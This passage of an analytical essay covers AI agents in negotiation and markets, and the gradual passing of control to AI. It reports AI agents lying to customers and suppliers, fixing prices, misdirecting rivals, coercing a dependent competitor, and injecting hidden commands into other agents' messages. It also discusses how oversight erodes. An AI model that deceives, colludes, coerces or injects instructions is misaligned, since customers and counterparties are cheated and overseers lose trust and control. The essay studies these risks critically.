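But the extortioner's opponent has some leverage. If he refuses to cooperate, he loses 0.91 a round and the extortioner loses 2.73, so someone who would rather take a loss than be cheated can punish extortion heavily. Extortioners also do badly against each other, since once both betray, neither ever cooperates again. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that such strategies tend to die out in evolving populations for this reason. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found the same year that generous strategies do better in large populations. When Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play against programs, the people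 partly gave in to extortion, but withheld enough cooperation that the generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones.

Indifference therefore has a weakness that is missing from the popular worry. An agent that gives others zero weight will not accept a loss just to punish an unfair partner. Unless it expects some future benefit from refusing, such as a reputation for toughness, it is an ideal target for extortion.

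### What happened when AI agents haggled

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, modelled their study on Axelrod's tournaments. They had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations in which every agent faced every other. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so they differed only in their instructions. In one task, agents bargained over the price of a chair, and each side could gain only at the other's expense. In the others, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate, and both sides could gain by giving way on different issues.

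Another model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, which included showing empathy, and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. In the two tasks with several issues, they earned fewer points per deal but more points overall. Dominant agents earned more per deal but reduced the total value the two sides created, and they were no more likely to reach agreement.

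A warm agent can do better overall by closing more deals, even if it earns less from each. In an invented example, a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and earns 60 points per deal, so it averages 48 points per negotiation. A dominant agent earns 70 points per deal but closes only 60% of its negotiations, so it averages 42. If it could close 70%, it would average 49 and come out slightly ahead. Ruthless dealing is therefore more likely to succeed when the other side can't easily walk away, as with a desperate seller.

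The agent best at claiming value for itself in the competition cheated, as its creator had instructed. It slipped commands into its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pushed back whenever they proposed worse terms than they had revealed. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4%, which kept it from winning. The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation and hid its notes from the other side. It reached agreement 81% of the time, ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, and left its counterparts among the most satisfied.

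The cheat lost partly because the competition awarded points for the other side's satisfaction. If only money had counted, it might have won. Each pair also negotiated only once, so nobody could retaliate later. Vaccaro and colleagues leave repeated dealings between agents with memories to future research. The small 2024 model used may also have been easier to trick than current ones.

The warmth in this competition was a way of talking that came from a line of instructions. Nothing suggests that the warm agents gave their counterparts' interests more weight than the cold ones did. If warmth helps close deals, a capable agent will learn to sound warm even if it is indifferent to people, so the AI bargainer that people worry about would probably be charming.

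### A vending machine and its competitors

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, gives them more time to be devious. In its Vending-Bench test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers by email, haggles, sets prices and handles complaints. In the version Andon Labs was using in early 2026, the simulation lasts a year and the agent's score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs instructs the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

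In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average, well ahead of the previous best of about $5,500. Opus 4.6 also lied. It promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then decided to keep the money. To get a lower price, it falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else.

In the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Opus 4.6 proposed that they all charge the same prices, and celebrated when its competitors raised theirs. When they asked where to buy stock, it sent them to expensive suppliers and did not reveal the cheap ones. When one competitor ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at a 75% markup.

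A few withheld refunds added little to Opus 4.6's balance of $8,000. Good purchasing probably mattered more, though some of it relied on false claims. The model had been told to do whatever it took, and at times it seemed to realise that it was in a simulation. The test is better evidence that an agent under such instructions will cheat than that cheating is profitable, since the simulated customers could not sue.

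Cooperation can harm people outside it, as when sellers fix prices. Two sellers who both charge high prices are in the prisoner's dilemma above. Each would gain by undercutting the other, but a price war would leave both with less. When they expect enough future business, they have reason to keep prices high, and their customers pay more.

Sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without discussing it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over hundreds of rounds. Each could see past prices but couldn't send messages, and its instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level, by an amount that varied with small changes in the wording of the instructions. The agents' written plans included avoiding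 a price war.

*Institutional AI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which simpler pricing programs, which learned by trial and error without communicating, also arrived at high prices. How stable those prices were depended on the timing of moves and on what each seller could observe. In other experiments, firms run by language models with memory divided markets between them, again without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) extends the research to markets where the sellers run on different models.

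These sellers were patient, tracked their rivals' prices and gave no weight to customers' interests. They didn't need to be ruthless towards one another. For people outside the deal, machines that cooperate well may therefore be a bigger problem than machines that betray each other.

### Persuading strangers

Bargaining also depends on persuasion, and AI already persuades people better than some experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI changed people's opinions more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. It also compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more.

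The AI also did better than the canvassers at raising money for charity. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 percentage points over a control group, while the AI raised it by an estimated 17 to 26 points or thereabouts. The researchers thought a conversation might lead to a donation in seven ways, including by stirring people's emotions, and people rated the AI higher on all seven.

The result is strong, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving to charity mostly isn't against people's interests. The conversations were also typed, so the canvassers couldn't use their faces or voices, and each was with a stranger who had no later chance to compare experiences with others. Changing someone's opinion once is much easier than keeping their trust for years while taking advantage of them.

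### From a good deal to lasting power

A good deal leaves an agent with more money. It adds to the agent's lasting power if the money buys things that make later deals easier, or if the other side can no longer do without the agent. For example, a grocer who bargains a farmer down on price makes more money that week, but he can set the price every week if he becomes the only buyer in the valley.

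CICERO bargained well enough to win at Diplomacy, but this gave it no power outside the game. There is one small example of an AI agent going further. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an early version of its model Mythos, in Andon Labs' vending test, had turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply to dictate its prices. Mythos didn't need to win any single negotiation by much, because the competitor had no other supplier.

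Evidence about people is a weak guide to an agent that deals ruthlessly at scale. Anderson's most ruthless participant had one body, one career and one reputation. He got tired, forgot things and had to sleep. An AI agent differs in each of these respects, but not all of these differences help it.

The number of copies of an agent matters most. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each of which makes 50 deals a day and gets £10 more from each deal than a person would. The company gains £500,000 a day, while a person with the same advantage who makes two deals a day gains £20. A small advantage in bargaining could therefore bring great wealth, whether or not the agent is ruthless. But copies also share a reputation. If the agent cheats in every deal and one victim in 10,000 finds out and publicizes it, the company will face about five scandals a day. The company's best defence would be to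 hide which agents are copies, so requiring agents to identify themselves would help people punish cheating.

Speed weakens punishment more directly. Suppose a contract covers 1,000 deals and the customer checks her accounts every Friday. Someone who makes ten deals a week can cheat on only ten before she reacts, but an agent that makes 200 a day can start on Monday and finish the whole contract before she looks. With the payoffs used earlier, cheating from the start beats honest dealing if the agent can complete more than half the deals before she reacts. She could have her own AI check every deal as it happens, which would put her back in the position of someone trading with an equal.

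Memory may help less than one would think. Press and Dyson proved that in their game, a player who remembers every round has no advantage over one who remembers only the last. Real bargaining is more complex, and an agent that remembers every concession a supplier has made in ten years would know a good deal about how much the supplier will concede. The effect of not getting tired is easier to predict. After hours of bargaining, people sometimes settle so that they can go home, while an agent can keep waiting.

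An experiment could test these advantages separately. Researchers would run a market for months with limited sums of real money. People and AI agents would trade in it, and could remember one another, share complaints and refuse to deal. The researchers would enter versions of the same model that are equally skilled but treat others differently. One would follow a rule to give some weight to other traders' losses. Another would aim only to increase its own balance, but would be free to act warmly. A third would try to beat its counterpart in every deal. The researchers would then vary the number of copies, their speed and whether other traders could recognise them.

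The final balances would show who bargains best. To measure power, researchers would also need to know how much the other traders would lose without each agent. An agent has little hold over a trader who would lose £5 a month by switching to somebody else, but can dictate terms to one who would lose his business. Towards the end, the researchers could take away some groups' means of punishment by hiding the complaints or announcing the last day of trading.

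The repeated-game model predicts that the agent set on winning every deal would do badly as long as others could refuse to deal with it. The agent that cared only about its balance would behave much like the considerate one until punishment stopped working, and then start to cheat. If it gained power over the other traders even while they could punish it, that would support the popular worry much better than studies of unpleasant people can.

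## Whether control could pass to AI systems without a seizure

Some researchers think a society could lose control to AI systems by coming to depend on them, without any system trying to take over. Similarly, a trader who can buy from only one supplier has lost some control over his business, even if the supplier has never cheated or threatened him. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the best-known account of how this could happen to a society.

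"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with why institutions serve people at all. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people. A government needs taxes, officials and soldiers, and a firm needs staff and customers. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has to keep them healthy enough to work and content enough not to desert.

AI could make governments less dependent on their people. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's wages and spending, so a long general strike threatens most of its income. Years later, a few companies that run AI systems pay 90% of its taxes. The same strike now threatens at most 10%. People still have the right to strike, but the government can ignore them with little loss of revenue. Kulveit and colleagues mention rentier states, whose rulers live on income such as oil money and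 so have less reason to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so this kind of income doesn't by itself determine whether a government answers to its people.

### Why people would hand decisions over

An October 2026 opinion piece from NDTV Profit argues that people may surrender control because delegating makes economic sense, since a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does. Suppose firms that leave most decisions to AI have a tenth of a market and grow by 10% a year, while the rest grow by 4%. If *s* is the delegating firms' share of the market, then after *t* years

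$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\left(\frac{1.10}{1.04}\right)^{t}$$

The share of firms that delegate to AI reaches about 25% after 20 years and just over half after 40, even if no manager changes her mind about AI. It reaches these levels sooner if the slower-growing firms copy the faster ones. But this growth depends on delegation making firms grow faster, and a firm whose AI makes expensive mistakes will shrink.

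States face similar pressure from their rivals, especially in war, where a commander who waits for a human decision may lose to one who doesn't. The pressure is gentler in private life, where someone who lets an assistant choose her energy supplier, then her pension, then how to vote on a local planning question saves an evening each time.

Drexler expected people to keep the slow, important decisions, but their control over those decisions may be only a formality. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests to check an AI's work may eventually approve them out of habit. A manager who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An organisation may also keep her in the process mainly to have someone to blame.

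### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence in the economy, politics and culture would decline together. People who no longer earn wages have less to spend on campaigns and can't threaten to strike, so they lose political influence. The state may then write laws that favour AI companies over households. If AI systems also produce most of what people read and watch, they help shape what voters ask for.

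A simple model shows why the strength of these links matters. Suppose each point of influence that people lose leads them to lose *k* more points elsewhere, which leads to a further loss of *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total loss is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

At *k* = 0.5, an initial loss of one point grows to a total of two, and at *k* = 0.9 it grows to ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured anything like *k* for a real society.

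Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that stories of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out people noticing and fighting back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to diverge, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. In the model, resistance lowers *k*. If *k* would have been 1.1 but people win back 0.3 of every point, it falls to 0.8, and an initial loss of one point grows to a total of five instead of growing until everything is lost.

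The textile workers are a discouraging example, because soldiers suppressed their revolt and the looms stayed. Those soldiers were people and might have refused. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička notes, assume that AI-equipped security forces would keep a revolt under control. Jedlička is still probably right that the decline would not be quiet. People would have some warning, but they might act on it only after resistance had stopped working.

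### The comparison with corporations

Some people think corporations are already powerful, goal-directed beings that don't care about us. Bakan (2003), in *The Corporation*, argues that the law creates them to behave much like psychopaths, with a mandate to pursue their own economic interest whatever harm that does to others. Publishers Weekly's review of the book quotes his claim that a corporation "can neither recognize nor act upon moral reasons to refrain from harming others." Many company lawyers would call this an exaggeration, since courts usually let directors treat outsiders generously if they can connect it to the firm's long-term interest. But the comparison with an indifferent AI doesn't depend on the legal claim. A firm that gives its neighbours no weight will dump its waste if cleaning it costs £1 million and the fine for dumping it is £200,000.

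In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought that technology billionaires who fear such a machine are describing their own companies, which pursue growth just as single-mindedly. Scott Alexander objected in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that this resemblance is no reason to dismiss the possibility of such a machine, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't mean nobody will ever build a fusion power plant.

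Alexander is right about the logic, and the comparison with corporations can even support the worry, because people built them on purpose and came to depend on them. But corporations have been powerful for centuries, and people can still regulate them, break them up and close them down. This raises the question of which checks on corporations would also work on AI systems.

The law would carry over best to AI systems. A fine, a licence or a claim for damages works on anything that needs money and permission to operate, whether or not it feels remorse. For now, every AI system on sale has an owner whom a court can punish. The law would restrain a system less if the state depended on it, as states sometimes depend on a bank that is too big to fail. Customers and shareholders would also keep some influence, provided they could understand what the system was doing and take their money elsewhere.

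AI systems would not depend on human staff as a corporation does. A firm that wants to fake its safety tests needs engineers to change the figures and managers to sign them, and any of these people might refuse or call a journalist. Suppose the fraud needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If AI systems that never refuse replace 17 of the 20, that chance rises to 0.95³, or about 86%. Developers could train AI systems to refuse too, and a few agents did refuse to join the attack on Hugging Face, but copies of one model will tend to refuse or comply together.

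Employees also restrain a firm in less obvious ways. They drink the water it pollutes, they vote, and they work limited hours. Regulators can just about keep up with a corporation because its people need time to meet and make decisions.

### Whether people could take the decisions back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose a great deal of power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that machines may take over the work, but people would still own the machines and receive the income, and could tax any AI that earned money for itself. The leaders of a few countries and companies would also have strong reasons to stop before they lost control, and their AI systems, if honest, would warn them. It offers a rough guess that, with the technical problem of alignment solved, a world where all people lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme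 concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One of the paper's authors replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a large say in what taxes were collected and could spend the proceeds, but now he has very little say in either. People might own AI companies in name while the AI systems decide what to do with the money. The author also pointed out that property rights and taxes work only if the state enforces them, so a population living on dividends would rely heavily on a state that no longer needed its labour.

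Another commenter thought the kings were a bad example. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. On this reading, people who are paying attention rarely lose power without being threatened, so an AI system would have to threaten somebody to get it. That is a good point about kings, who had armies and knew what they were losing, but it applies less to a shareholder who gets a larger dividend every year and has never tried to change what her company does.

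The critic also says that handing over decisions isn't always a loss. A patient under anaesthetic gives a surgeon complete control and is better off for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts dependence as disempowerment only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. According to *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), people who delegate stay in charge only if they can shape the goals, get reasons they can use, object and obtain a remedy, take part in the work, and fall back on something else when dependence becomes dangerous. The patient can do most of these things, since she chose the operation, can sue afterwards and can find another surgeon.

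The ability to fall back on human work is the easiest to lose without noticing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper, proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding lost human skills costs so much compared with keeping the AI that no institution would rationally do it. The paper also warns that a formal complaints procedure can make matters worse by making people feel heard while the institution hands over even more control. That is possible, but a procedure that regularly changes decisions would have the opposite effect, and one can check whether a given procedure does.

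Past automation is probably the critics' best evidence. Machines took over weaving, lift operating and arithmetic, and people still run the firms and governments that use them. But each of those machines replaced only part of what people could do, so institutions still needed people for the rest. If AI systems came to do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply, people might keep some jobs through comparative advantage but have little bargaining power. We can't learn from history what would happen then, because no society has been in that position.

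### A route that needs no ambitious machine

Competition alone can shift decisions to AI systems, even if no AI system wants power or works out why power would be useful. Firms and states that delegate more to AI grow at the expense of those that delegate less. So someone could reject instrumental convergence entirely and still worry about gradual disempowerment.

Indifference matters much more. If institutions keep whatever performs best, people's welfare counts only where it affects performance. AI systems that gave people's interests proper weight could interrupt this process by warning voters or declining to help. Kulveit and colleagues expect an institution's AI systems to serve the institution instead, and an AI that faithfully serves a ministry may not help the people the ministry ignores. The critic answers that people could set millions of AI researchers to work on any remaining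 misalignment, so a mildly indifferent AI might not stay indifferent for long. But he admits that companies might sell AI that flatters its users instead of warning them, because users prefer flattery.

Narrow systems can contribute as well. A program that scores benefit claims for fraud has no plans and no knowledge of politics, but it can replace a clerk who would have noticed that an honest mother had forgotten a signature. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a program that scored their claims for risk. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Voters, journalists and parliament could still correct the system, which supports the critics, but it took them years, and by then many families had lost their savings or their homes. Keeping AI narrow and short-sighted would therefore not prevent control from passing to AI in this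 way, although it would make a seizure of power much less likely.

The two dangers can also combine. An agent that did want control would find it much easier to get in a society that had already forgotten how to manage without AI.

### Alexandr Wang's warning

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, brought the subject to a much larger audience on 22 November 2026, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous 167-year-old problem. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thought avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". He also expected AI to speed up nearly every field beyond what people could understand or monitor. If that happens, people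 will approve decisions they can't check, even if every system behaves well.

The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang didn't say whether Meta was also on the default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, was more critical. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Wang offered no alternative and never suggested that Meta should slow down or that the government should make it do so.

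Wang answered part of this the next day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He said the path was not inevitable, and that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of for AI that improves itself. That might delay a superintelligence, but it could also speed up a gradual handover, because people come to rely on AI by using it. Wang's warning is good evidence that people in the industry take the possibility seriously, though it adds little to the evidence that this is happening.

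### Signs that it is happening, or isn't

A useful way to tell who is in charge would be to measure whether people could still change the result of an AI system's decisions if they wanted to. The number of decisions AI systems make won't show this, and neither will how often people overrule them, since people should overrule a good system less often.

| Measurement | If control is passing to AI | If people are keeping it |
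|---|---|---|
| Errors that testers plant among an AI's recommendations | Reviewers catch fewer each year | Reviewers go on catching most of them |
| Drills in which an organisation switches its AI off | Staff can no longer do the essential work | The work continues, more slowly |
| Complaints against automated decisions | The decisions nearly always stand, even when outside auditors find them wrong | Successful complaints change decisions and the rules behind them |
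| Instructions from owners, ministers or voters to change course | The system's operators explain why they can't | The change happens |
| The state's dependence on ordinary people for money and security | It falls, and no new legal protections replace it | It holds steady, or new protections make up for the fall |

Suppose a hospital plants 100 wrong doses a year in its pharmacists' practice cases. If the pharmacists catch 90 in the first year and 40 in the fifth, they are losing the ability to supervise the AI system, even if it makes fewer mistakes than ever.

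One bad row need not mean much. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars any more, but owners still control where their ships go. It would be more worrying if several rows got worse together in countries with different governments, and if attempts to reverse the trend kept failing. Researchers could track those attempts by recording every case in which a board, a council or a parliament decides to take a job back from an AI system, how long this takes and what it costs. If it usually takes a few months, people are still in charge. If it begins to take years, or if boards and parliaments stop trying because they can't afford to, control is passing to the systems without any of them having seized it.
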